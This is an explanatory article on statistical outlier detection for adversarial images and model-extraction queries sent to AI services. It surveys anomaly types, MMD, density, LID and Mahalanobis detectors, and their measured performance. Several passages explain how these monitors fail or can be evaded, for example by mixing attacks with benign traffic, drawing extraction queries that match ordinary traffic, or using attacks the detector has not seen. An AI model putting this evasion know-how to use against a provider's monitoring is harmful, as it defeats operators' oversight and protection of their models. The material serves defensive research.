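# Statistical outlier detection for adversarial and model-extraction queries

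## What are point, contextual and collective anomalies in queries to a model?

Outlier detection is a family of statistical methods for finding data that do not fit the pattern of the rest. Banks use it to detect stolen cards, and network operators use it to detect break-ins. Companies that sell access to machine-learning models can apply the same methods to the queries they receive. A query is one input sent to a model, such as an image or a written prompt. The idea is that attackers send queries that differ measurably from ordinary ones, and that the provider can act on the difference.

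A point anomaly is a query that is unusual in itself. A contextual anomaly is unusual only for the account that sent it or the hour it arrived. A collective anomaly is a group of queries that are each ordinary but unusual together, such as four thousand similar queries from the same customer. A method that finds one kind of anomaly can miss another entirely. Much of the literature uses "anomaly" and "outlier" interchangeably.

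### The attacks, and what each side can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, sometimes only very slightly, to make the model get it wrong. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey of unusual inputs to neural networks, illustrates this with pandas and gibbons. A slight change to a picture of one animal moves it across the boundary between the two classes, so the network labels it as the other. With a language model, the altered input is a prompt, perhaps with extra characters added to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

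Model extraction is the copying of a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers to chosen queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the attacker sends queries, trains a substitute model on the answers, and uses what they reveal to choose more informative queries for the next round, so that fewer are needed in total. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation and is legitimate in itself. It becomes extraction when the copier has no permission, and AI companies have reported campaigns of that kind against their own models. Extraction can also help with adversarial attacks, because an attacker who has a good copy can work out adversarial examples on it in private.

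Most commercial models sit behind an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs without showing the model's structure or parameters. Customers see only their own inputs and the outputs they receive. The provider sees every input and output, the internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes between the two), the account behind each query, and the time it arrived. The log doesn't record a query's purpose, so the provider cannot see whether an answer ended up in someone's homework or in another model's training data. Zhao and colleagues count query monitoring among the defences open to such services, but they add that defending a service at scale takes resources and that protection trades off against the quality of the service.

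The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe what an attacker knows about the model, but not what they know about the detector. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Someone who downloads a model with public weights has white-box knowledge of it but may know nothing about the monitoring that a hosting company has added to its own copy. A black-box customer may have read the paper that describes the detector and know which statistic it computes, though perhaps not the value at which it raises an alarm. Attackers can also learn about the detector by watching which queries the service refuses and which accounts it closes. An adaptive attack is one designed with the defence in mind. A claim that a detector catches 95% of white-box attacks is hard to interpret without knowing whether those attackers also knew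 about the detector.

### The three definitions

The classification in general use comes from *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of methods from fields as different as card fraud and medical records. A point anomaly is a single item that is unusual compared with the rest of the data. The survey's example is a card payment far above a person's normal range of spending. This is the simplest type, and most research deals with it.

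A contextual anomaly is an item that is unusual only in a particular context. Chandola and colleagues split each item's attributes into contextual attributes, which describe its surroundings, such as the time or place, and behavioural attributes, which describe what happened there, such as the temperature or the amount spent. The detector judges the behavioural attributes given the contextual ones. At the same weather station, a temperature of 35°F is normal in winter but anomalous in summer. If a shopper usually spends $100 a week, and $1,000 in the week of Christmas, then spending $1,000 in a week of July is anomalous. The analyst has to specify the context, so the method doesn't work where nobody can say which context is relevant.

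A collective anomaly is a group of related items that is unusual together, though each item may be ordinary. In an electrocardiogram, a low value is normal, but the same value held for too long is a sign of a premature heartbeat. Chandola and colleagues also describe a log of computer events in which a buffer overflow (a way of breaking into a program), a remote login and a file transfer are each harmless elsewhere, but together indicate a break-in followed by the copying of data. Collective anomalies can exist only where items are related, for example by order in time or links in a network. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives an example closer to an AI provider's concerns, in which fake accounts in a social network can form an exceptionally dense cluster even though each one looks as normal as a real account.

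### One query log

An invented log shows how the definitions apply to queries. Suppose that a provider's model accepts pictures and text, and that one day's log holds a million queries from 20,000 accounts. Among them are these:

| Time | Account | What it sent |
|---|---|---|
| 14:07 | A photo-sharing app | One street photograph covered in coloured speckle |
| 01:00 to 04:00 | A freight company, a customer for three years | 3,000 scanned invoices |
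| 01:00 to 04:00 | A personal account, two days old | 3,000 scanned invoices |
| 09:00 to 17:00 | A personal account, one year old | 4,000 versions of a request to explain why bread rises |

The speckled photograph is a point anomaly. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, but in this one they do not, so a detector can flag it using only the picture and a general model of what pictures look like.

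Inspecting the inputs does not help with the invoices. Each invoice is ordinary, and so is the nightly total, because many businesses run a batch job of that size while their offices are closed. The two rows have identical behavioural attributes (number, hour, content) and differ only in their contextual attributes. An established company with a nightly job is expected to send 3,000 requests, but a personal account opened two days ago very rarely sends that many. A detector that pooled all accounts and looked for unusual totals would pass both rows or, with a stricter setting, flag both.

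The bread prompts are a collective anomaly because only their number, 4,000, is unusual. They vary in wording, length and intended reader (a child, a chemist, a baker), and any one of them could have come from anybody. They arrived during working hours from an established account. The sender may be mapping how the model's answers change with the wording, which would help someone who wants to copy the model, but may equally be writing a textbook or testing whether the model contradicts itself.

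### The type depends on the unit

Whether an anomaly is point, contextual or collective depends on what the provider counts as one item as much as on the queries. Suppose the provider writes one row for each account instead of judging queries one at a time. The row records how many queries the account sent, how many subjects they covered, and how similar its prompts were to one another on average. The similarity figure can come from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent inputs so that similar inputs lie close together. A typical row might show 40 queries, 12 subjects and a similarity of 0.2. The bread account's row shows 4,000 queries, one subject and a similarity of 0.95, which puts it far from all the others among 20,000 rows. The collective anomaly has become a point anomaly, and any ordinary method for point anomalies will find it.

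This is a standard technique. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2007), a longer technical report that preceded their published survey, describes it as a general approach to sequences, in which the analyst converts each sequence into a fixed set of features and runs a point detector on the result. If every sequence has ten events, each becomes a record with ten attributes. If the lengths differ, the analyst can sort the values into bins and treat the bins as features, or skip the features and measure the longest subsequence that two sequences share. Converting sequences to features lets the provider use the best-developed methods in the field, but it discards whatever the features leave out. In the bread example, it discards the order of the prompts, so the detector can't pick up that each prompt built on the previous answer.

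A provider can always choose between several units for grouping queries, and the wrong choice can hide an attack. Chandola and colleagues note a similar choice in telephone fraud, where an analyst can group calls by hour, day, user or area. If 4,000 accounts had each sent one bread prompt, every account's row would look normal. The group would appear only in a unit that combines queries from different accounts, such as a traffic window (the batch of queries received in a set interval and judged together).

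Context and unit also interact. The 3,000 invoices had to be combined into one item, a nightly total, before the age of the account could make that item look odd. The card examples in the 2009 survey contain a similar shift, though the survey doesn't discuss it at length. A very large payment is a point anomaly when the data set holds one person's transactions. When a bank compares each new transaction with the cardholder's profile, the survey calls the anomalies contextual, with the user as the context, even if the payment is the same.

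### Rival ways of sorting anomalies

In *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies*, Foorthuis (2020) criticizes the classification mainly for overlaps like these. A collective anomaly can also be contextual, as the 2009 survey concedes, so the classes do not separate anomalies into distinct types. Foorthuis also objects that the classes are very abstract, and that "contextual" depends on which attributes an analyst treats as context. His alternative typology uses only properties of the data. Its five dimensions are the type of data, whether the oddity lies in one attribute or in the relation between several, whether the anomaly is a single case or an aggregate, the structure of the data set, and the distribution of its values. These yield three broad groups, nine basic types and 63 subtypes. A person 246 cm tall belongs to the first group, because the height alone is odd. A ten-year-old 180 cm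 tall belongs to the second, because only the combination of age and height is odd. A winter with many unusually warm days belongs to the third, because it is an aggregate.

Two details of this typology apply to query logs. First, if an analyst transforms the data, the derived data set becomes the new starting point, which is consistent with what happened to the bread account. Second, Foorthuis points out that where nearly every value is unique, the repeated values are the exceptions. Free-text prompts are largely like this because people rarely phrase a question exactly as someone else did, so a tight cluster of near-copies may be the anomaly even though it is the densest part of the data.

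For queries to a model, the older scheme still seems more useful, despite some overlap between its categories. It identifies the data a provider's detector needs: the query alone, the query and its context, or many queries at once.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) keeps the three types and adds a distinction that cuts across them. Low-level anomalies lie in fine detail, such as the texture of an image or the spelling of a word, while semantic anomalies lie in what the item is about. The speckled street scene is a low-level anomaly, and a clean X-ray sent to a service that identifies garden plants would be a semantic one. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) uses the same distinction and warns that both kinds may overlap with the other types.

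The distinction matters because distance between raw inputs is a poor guide to meaning. A picture of a dog can be closer in pixel values to a picture of a cat with similar fur than pictures of two cat breeds are to each other. A detector that works on pixels will tend to miss such a dog, and one that works on embeddings will catch it only if the embedding separates dogs from cats. Adversarial images are hard to fit into this scheme because the model assigns them to a different class even though only the fine detail has changed and a human still sees the same subject.

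Ruff and colleagues also restate the three types in terms of probability. A point anomaly is an item x with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺(x) is the probability density of normal data at x and τ is a small number. A contextual anomaly has a low conditional density p⁺(x | t), which is the density of x given the context t. A collective anomaly is a series with a low joint density, which can be tiny even when every member has a high density on its own.

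Chandola and colleagues describe a method from earlier work by Ye for calculating the joint density. It uses normal data to estimate the probability of each event given the one before it, multiplies those probabilities along a new sequence, and takes the inverse of the product as the anomaly score. Suppose that ordinary users change subject after 70% of their prompts and stay on the same subject after the other 30%. Staying once is common, but staying twenty times in a row has a probability of 0.3²⁰, or about 3.5 in 100 billion. A particular run of twenty steps with the normal proportion of six stays and fourteen changes has a probability of 0.3⁶ × 0.7¹⁴, or about 5 in a million. The run of twenty stays is therefore about 140,000 times less likely, although no single step in it is unusual. Because the method uses only the previous event to predict the next, it cannot detect patterns that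 depend on a longer history.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many detectors output an anomaly score, a measure of how unusual an item is, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Given a density p⁺, a natural score is −log p⁺(x), which rises as the density falls. The threshold can be based on the tolerated rate of false alarms. For some small share α, Ruff and colleagues define the normal region as the smallest one that holds at least 1 − α of the normal data. For a standard bell curve and α = 5%, that region runs from −1.96 to 1.96. A provider has no such formula for its traffic, but it can score 1,000 accounts that it believes to be benign and set the threshold at the 990th-lowest score, which leaves ten of those accounts, or 1%, above it.

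A detector's results are described by its false-positive rate, the share of benign items, accounts or periods that raise an alarm, and its detection rate, the share of attacks that do. Raising the alarm threshold tends to lower both, so either rate means little without the other. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 benign accounts and 50 attackers, a low threshold might catch 45 attackers and flag 60 benign accounts, for a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 6%. A higher threshold might catch 30 attackers and flag five benign accounts, for rates of 60% and 0.5%. Chandola and colleagues observe that when the data run to millions of items, a false-positive rate of a few per cent can overwhelm the analyst who has to read the alarms. If attacks are rare, most of those alarms will be false.

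The unit also matters for false positives, because a low rate per query can produce a high rate per account. If a detector flags 1% of benign queries and false alarms are independent, a customer who sends 100 benign queries a day has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of triggering no alarms that day. A provider that suspended accounts after a single alarm would suspend nearly two-thirds of such customers on the first day.

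A threshold set this way also depends on the quality of the sample used to set it. Ruff and colleagues describe real data as a mixture in which a share η of the items are unnoticed anomalies. The larger that share, the more the boundary of "normal" shifts to include them. If an extraction campaign was already running when the provider collected its baseline, the baseline includes the campaign's queries. Normal behaviour also drifts, so a threshold that suited one month's traffic may produce many false alarms after a new feature attracts different customers.

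### Measuring the distance between two samples

Some detectors compare a whole group of queries with a reference sample of ordinary ones. A common measure for this is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which says how far two samples are from sharing one distribution. It needs a kernel k(a, b), a function that is large when a and b are similar and close to zero when they are far apart. For items x and x′ from one sample and y and y′ from the other, the squared MMD is

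MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where E stands for the average over pairs. The first two terms measure how similar the items are within each sample, and the last measures how similar they are across the samples. If both samples come from one distribution, the similarity across matches the similarity within, and the terms roughly cancel.

This example computes MMD² for the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3} with the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²). Within {0, 1} there are four ordered pairs, counting each point's pair with itself. Two have a kernel value of 1 and two have exp(−1) ≈ 0.368, so the average is 0.684. The average within {2, 3} is the same. Across the samples, the pair (1, 2) gives 0.368, the pairs (0, 2) and (1, 3) give exp(−4) ≈ 0.018 each, and (0, 3) gives exp(−9) ≈ 0.0001, for an average of 0.101. So MMD² = 0.684 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.101 ≈ 1.17. Some versions of the formula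 leave out the self-pairs, which lowers the within-sample averages to 0.368 and MMD² to about 0.53, so two published values of MMD are comparable only if both include self-pairs or both leave them out.

MMD can detect differences that a comparison of averages would miss. The samples {0, 3} and {1, 2} both have a mean of 1.5, but the same calculation gives an MMD² of about 0.80 because the first sample is more spread out. This is useful for queries because 4,000 near-identical prompts could centre on the subjects people ordinarily ask about and still be clustered far too tightly.

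Like any other score, this number needs a threshold. One way to set it is to pool the two samples, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the real one. The four numbers above can be split into pairs in only three ways, which give values of about 1.17, 0.80 and 0.47. The real split gives the highest value, but a random split would match it one time in three, which is too often to count as evidence, so the test needs larger samples to be useful.

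### Unusual queries and malicious ones

All of these methods measure how rare something is, but a provider wants to know whether it is hostile. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* classifies adversarial examples as intentional anomalies, and inputs that are outside the training distribution or of a kind new to the model as unintentional ones. Many unintentional anomalies come from innocent users. A scratched lens can produce the speckled photograph, and the two-day-old account may belong to a freelance bookkeeper with a backlog. The provider can't distinguish these users from attackers by the anomaly score alone.

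Attacks can also look ordinary. Chandola and colleagues list among the basic difficulties of the field that malicious adversaries adapt to make their actions appear normal. The 2007 report gives the example of a computer worm whose traffic outnumbers legitimate traffic, so a method that treats common traffic as normal would label the worm's traffic normal and the legitimate traffic anomalous. It also shows that when anomalies form a tight cluster of significant size, methods based on clustering or nearest neighbours will treat them as normal, because each one has many close neighbours. A patient attacker copying a model can avoid forming a cluster at all. If the attacker's queries are a random draw from those that real users ask, they have the same distribution as ordinary traffic, so the true MMD between the two is zero and no threshold on the content of the queries will separate them.

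## Can a single adversarial input be recognised as an outlier?

A detector that classifies each query on its own is the simplest kind to run, because it needs no record of earlier queries and no account information. Most research on such detectors concerns images. In 2017 and 2018, several groups proposed statistical scores for detecting adversarial images, each addressing a weakness in an earlier one. They tested the scores on small images and on networks that are tiny by current standards, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the scores as baselines or build them into detectors for larger models.

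### Why an adversarial image might be unusual

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Nearly all such lists look like static, and the few that look like photographs occupy a thin region called the data manifold. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that adversarial images lie off this manifold. They reasoned that moving along the manifold changes what a picture shows, so that a cat can gradually become a dog. An adversarial change leaves the cat looking like a cat, so they concluded that it must move the image off the manifold, where the network had no training images.

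Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued by contradiction that adversarial examples have a different distribution from the training data. If the distributions were the same, the network would classify the examples correctly, and they would not be adversarial.

Both arguments have gaps. The argument by contradiction concerns adversarial examples as a group, and two groups can differ even if most members of one would fit into the other. Networks also misclassify many natural images. The network that Feinman and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, misclassified 17.4% of the ordinary test images, and an attacker who needs only a wrong answer could send one of those.

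The early experiments use the same few attacks, most of which rely on the network's gradient, which measures how the error changes with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the error. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in smaller steps. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few influential pixels by a large amount. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) uses optimisation to find a small change that fools the network. These are white-box attacks on the network. Except where noted, the attackers in the experiments below did not try to avoid the detector.

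### Testing a batch

Grosse and colleagues began with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two samples. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the MMD between unaltered training and test images was 0.105. After an FGSM attack with ε = 0.07 it was 0.281, and with ε = 0.275 it was 0.603. Attacks that changed few pixels had much less effect on the MMD. JSMA, which changed about 20 pixels, gave 0.14, and an attack on decision trees that changed one pixel on average gave 0.10, no more than the unaltered images. Harmless changes could have larger effects than attacks. Mirroring the digits gave 0.306, and subsampling their pixels gave 2.159.

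The researchers set the threshold by resampling the data 10,000 times, and raised an alarm if a value that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. They ran the test 200 times at each batch size and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 runs raised an alarm. About one in twenty benign batches raised a false alarm.

For most combinations of attack and data, 50 adversarial examples were enough for detection. Detecting JSMA on the MNIST neural network took 100, or 50 when images were compared class by class. Detecting an attack on support vector machines took only 10. The decision-tree attack on MNIST went undetected even at a batch size of 500.

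This test cannot show whether a single input is adversarial, because one image gives almost no information about the distribution it came from. Grosse and colleagues tried the test on single images, along with some simple outlier rules, and found that many of these methods did not work on data with so many dimensions. When the test flags a batch, it doesn't identify which images are adversarial. The test also weakens when an attacker mixes adversarial images with benign ones, and a provider with many customers would receive such a mix anyway.

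### A class for outliers

The researchers added an output class for adversarial examples to the network, so a ten-class digit classifier would have eleven. They trained an ordinary network, made adversarial examples against it, and then trained a new network on batches that were two-thirds ordinary images and one-third adversarial ones. They computed the test attacks on the new network itself, so the attacker had the detector's parameters, but later optimisation-based attacks were more effective against it.

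On MNIST, the extra class caught at least 99.78% of FGSM images at ε = 0.2 and above, and 83.76% of JSMA images. It wrongly flagged about 0.5% of benign test images. The network's accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

Results on other data were much more mixed. The extra class gave little protection on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps where the task is to recognise malware from features that are either present or absent, although it raised the average number of features JSMA had to change to succeed from 2.3 to 5.8. On a set of blood-serum measurements, a neural network with the extra class misclassified only 0.7% of the strongest FGSM examples, but logistic regression, a simpler model, still misclassified 87.2%.

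The extra class made it possible to detect single adversarial inputs, but it replaced the statistical test with ordinary supervised learning. The network learns to recognise known attacks and has no explicit measure of distance from normal data. Later detectors went back to measuring that distance.

### Density and uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues measured distance inside the network instead of on the pixels. Each layer of a network turns the image into a new list of numbers, called features, and the last layers tend to put images of one class close together. If φ(x) is the list in the last hidden layer for image x, and the network assigns x to class t, then the density score is

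K(x) = Σ k(φ(x), φ(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of class t, and the kernel k is close to zero for distant pairs. If an altered cat gets the label "dog" but lies far from the training dogs, its density is low.

The score can fail when the altered image lands close to the training dogs without being one of them. For such cases the researchers added a measure of the network's uncertainty based on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off part of the network. They left dropout on and ran each image 50 times. The uncertainty is the variance of the outputs:

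U(x) = average of ŷ² − (average of ŷ)²

where ŷ is the output for one class, and the final figure averages U over the classes. If four runs give "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. Four runs of 0.9 would give zero. High variance suggests that the image lies near a boundary between classes.

The uncertainty and density scores can each catch attacks that the other misses. One version of BIM (BIM-A) stops as soon as the network gives a wrong answer, while another (BIM-B) continues well past that point. On CIFAR-10, only 4.0% of BIM-B images had a higher uncertainty than their originals, because the attack had pushed them far into the wrong class, where the network is consistently wrong. But 98.8% of them had a lower density than their originals.

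A logistic regression combined the two scores. Its results, like most in this literature, are given as AUC, the chance that a random adversarial image gets a higher anomaly score than a random benign one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Across all attacks, the AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The weakest result was 72.2%, for FGSM on CIFAR-10. The benign images included copies with random noise of the same size as the attack, so a detector could not succeed just by spotting noise.

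The uncertainty score also limits which networks the method can be used on, because it depends on dropout. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) considers this a drastic limitation, since newer techniques were already replacing dropout in network design.

### The dimension of the neighbourhood

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, showed that density can be the same for two points whose neighbours are arranged differently. They constructed a normal point and an adversarial point with equal kernel density, each with 50 neighbours within the same radius and at the same average distance. The normal point's neighbours lay roughly along a line, while the adversarial point's spread out in more directions.

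Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this spread by how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours along a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by about 1,000 in ten dimensions. Natural images lie close to a manifold of fairly low dimension. An attack can alter every pixel independently, so the altered image should have neighbours in many more directions. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

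LID(x) = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ / r_k))

Suppose one image has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has neighbours at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. The average distance is 2.5 for both, but the estimated dimension is about 1.7 for the first and 8.5 for the second. In a high-dimensional space, most neighbours lie near the outer edge of the neighbourhood, so their distances are nearly equal and the estimate is high.

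The detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at each layer, using the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 ordinary images, and combines the estimates with a logistic regression. LID outperformed density and dropout uncertainty in every test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which covered FGSM, both versions of BIM, JSMA and a C&W-type optimisation attack. For the optimisation attack on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 98.9%, against 93.8% for density and uncertainty combined. FGSM on CIFAR-10 was harder to detect, with an AUC of 82.4%.

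These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers discarded every benign image that the network misclassified before any attack, which for CIFAR-10 was about 15% of the test set. A provider can't discard its customers' difficult images, and those may also be outliers.

### Mahalanobis distance

Density and LID both use straight-line distance, which weights every direction equally. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) instead bases its score on the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features normally vary together.

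Take two features with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that when one is high the other usually is too. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, at √2 ≈ 1.41. The squared Mahalanobis distance is zᵀΣ⁻¹z, where z is the point's offset from the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which here has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. For two features a and b with these values, the formula becomes

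(a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

The point (1, 1) gives 0.4 / 0.36 ≈ 1.1, and (1, −1) gives 3.6 / 0.36 = 10. The second point is much more unusual because its features have opposite signs. An attack that changes many features slightly can produce unusual combinations like this without making any single feature extreme.

Lee and colleagues applied this to a network's features f(x). They calculated the mean μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, and defined the score as

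M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class, so a low score means an unusual image. Sharing one covariance matrix across classes has a theoretical justification, because if each class follows a bell curve with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form that a standard classifier's last layer produces. The method also nudges each image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which helps separate normal images from abnormal ones, and takes a weighted sum of the scores from several layers.

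Combining scores from several layers avoids guessing which layer will reveal an attack. Ma and colleagues found that LID separated adversarial images better in the deeper layers of their CIFAR-10 network. Lee and colleagues found that for DeepFool, an attack that searches for a nearly minimal change, early layers could give better Mahalanobis scores than the final layer.

Mahalanobis distance beat LID in most tests on DenseNet and ResNet, which covered CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100 and the attacks FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W. For C&W against ResNet on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 95.8% with Mahalanobis distance and 82.2% with LID. Ma and colleagues had reported 98.9% with LID for a similar attack on the same data set but a different network. A detector's result on one network is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another.

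Even a detector with an AUC of 95.8% can miss many attacks if the provider sets a threshold that keeps false alarms low. If the scores of benign and adversarial images were normally distributed with equal variance, it would catch about 55% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, or 79% at 5%. At the 1% rate, a service that receives a million benign images a day would have 10,000 false alarms a day and still miss nearly half of the attacks.

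### Attacks that the detector has not seen

A pure outlier detector would need only normal data, and parts of these methods meet that standard. The MMD test needs only a reference sample, and the densities, class means and covariance matrices come from ordinary images. But the detectors with the best figures also used attack examples. The outlier class is trained on them directly. Feinman and colleagues trained their combined detector on images from all the attack types they tested it on, although they call their method "oblivious to the attack algorithm". Ma and colleagues used attacks to choose the number of neighbours and to weight the layers. Lee and colleagues set their layer weights and the size of the nudge using normal images and adversarial versions of them.

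All of these detectors may therefore do worse on a new attack. Grosse and colleagues found that an outlier class trained on JSMA images caught 96.6% of FGSM images at ε = 0.275, but one trained on FGSM images caught only 9.63% of JSMA images. Training on JSMA, the subtler attack, seems to have covered the cruder FGSM as well.

Lee and colleagues ran the most systematic of the early comparisons. They trained each detector first on the attack used in the test, and then on FGSM alone. These are the AUC figures for ResNet on CIFAR-10:

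| Detector | Test attack | Trained on the test attack | Trained on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and prediction confidence | BIM | 82.3% | 16.2% |
| | DeepFool | 81.1% | 76.8% |
| | C&W | 55.9% | 56.3% |
| LID | BIM | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| | DeepFool | 88.5% | 71.9% |
| | C&W | 82.2% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis | BIM | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| | DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| | C&W | 95.8% | 93.9% |

An AUC of 16.2% is worse than guessing. The detector usually rated BIM images as more normal than benign ones because the signs it had learned from FGSM were reversed for BIM. Ma and colleagues found a more extreme case: a dropout-uncertainty detector trained on FGSM had an AUC of 2.65% on the version of BIM that moves images far past the decision boundary. Reversing the score would give an excellent detector, but a provider facing a new attack would not know to reverse it.

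LID and Mahalanobis distance are more stable, although not on every data set. When the detectors were trained only on FGSM, LID's AUC for BIM on CIFAR-100 fell from 96.9% to 55.8%, and Mahalanobis distance's AUC for DeepFool on SVHN fell from 95.7% to 72.2%.

Adversarial images can also be new to a detector because a black-box attacker made them on a substitute network. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found LID ineffective against such images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The outlier class did better. In its MNIST tests, it caught 97% of JSMA images made on a substitute without the extra class, compared with 83.76% of those made on the defended network itself. The weakness Lu and colleagues found may therefore be specific to LID.

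### Detectors for larger models

Many developers of image models start from an encoder pre-trained on a very large dataset, and the features from such an encoder might help detect unseen attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained on FGSM alone averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. This is a fairly mild test because many of those attacks are closely related to FGSM. TIPIM, which the paper likens to physical rather than digital alterations, was harder to detect, and the macro-F1 score fell to 84.39%. This score averages over the clean and adversarial classes and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.

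Testing on unseen attacks has become more common. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes a detector that uses features of the image itself instead of the network's activations. It tests the detector on 16 combinations in which the training and test attacks differed, and reports substantial gains over earlier methods.

The scores from 2018 are still in use. *Protego* (2025), a detector for vision transformers, uses LID as its baseline on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026), a new method matched or beat the older detectors on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and BIM, but lost to the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100 under C&W and DeepFool. The paper suggests that the new method's covariance estimates become unstable when there are many features and classes.

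*GeoDetect* (2026) applies nearest-neighbour distance, LID, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density to vision-language models. These models, of which CLIP is the best known, place pictures and written descriptions in one embedding space, so a service can classify a picture by finding the closest description, without training a new classifier.

The shared space also makes a different measurement possible. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare each picture with a fixed bank of general prompts that are separate from the classes the service uses. The result is a list of similarities, one per prompt. An altered ship may match "a photo of a truck" with high confidence, yet have an odd pattern of similarities to everything else. The prompts fall into seven categories, and for each category k the detector calculates

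R_k(x) = (s_k − s̄_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (s_k − s̄_k)

where s_k holds the picture's similarities to the prompts in that category, and s̄_k and Σ_k are their mean and covariance over clean images. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance again, on responses to text instead of a layer's features. The detector adds other measurements, such as how much the responses change when the picture is slightly transformed, and a small neural network classifies the result.

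Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three versions of CLIP-style models against five kinds of attack. They report strong detection when the training and test attacks match, and "substantial" performance when they don't. Their detector also beat detectors based on embedding geometry under one controlled protocol. The experiments don't closely resemble a commercial service, because the images came from small research data sets such as CIFAR-10 and the image encoders of both transformers they tested have under 100 million parameters.

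In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) try to prove that detection must succeed. They compare a picture's position in a network's embedding with its position after rounding. To round the picture, they scale each pixel to a whole number and move it to a neighbouring prime, up or down according to a secret bit. With two decimal places, a pixel of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so it ends as 0.37 or 0.41. A change to 0.385 still gives 38, so the rounding removes it, but the change can still move the picture in the embedding. The detector checks for mismatches between the picture's neighbours in the two spaces.

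The proof depends on assumptions about how the data vary and how large the gaps between primes are. In practice, many attacks are too large for the rounding to remove. With four decimal places, rounding can absorb a change of at most about 0.0018, while attacks in the literature typically allow at least 1/255, or about 0.0039, per pixel. The method therefore relies on the two spaces reacting differently to a change, even when the change survives the rounding.

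*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gives a simpler guarantee, which does not require adversarial images to be rare or far from the data. If there is a limit on how fast a network's outputs change as its input changes, any image that a small alteration has pushed into a new class must be close to the boundary between classes. Rejecting every image within the corresponding margin therefore catches every successful attack up to a chosen size ε. This holds exactly for SortNet, a network designed so that its maximum rate of change is known.

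For ordinary networks, the detector has to approximate that rate. The paper reports that the approximate versions also reached 100% detection within a small ε on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the false-positive rate rises with ε, because a wider margin includes more benign images that lie near a boundary.

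## Does outlier detection work on prompts to language models?

Detectors for adversarial images look for a small change to a normal picture. With a language model, the attacker has no reason to keep the change small, because people rarely inspect a prompt before the model answers it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that only the model's maximum input length limits how much an attacker can add, and that this limit is usually too large to matter.

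Text is also discrete. A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could make a pixel slightly brighter, but must swap it for a different one. This makes automated attacks easier to notice and means they need much more computation. Jain and colleagues estimate that a leading attack on language models takes roughly 100,000 to 1 million times as much computation as attacks on images.

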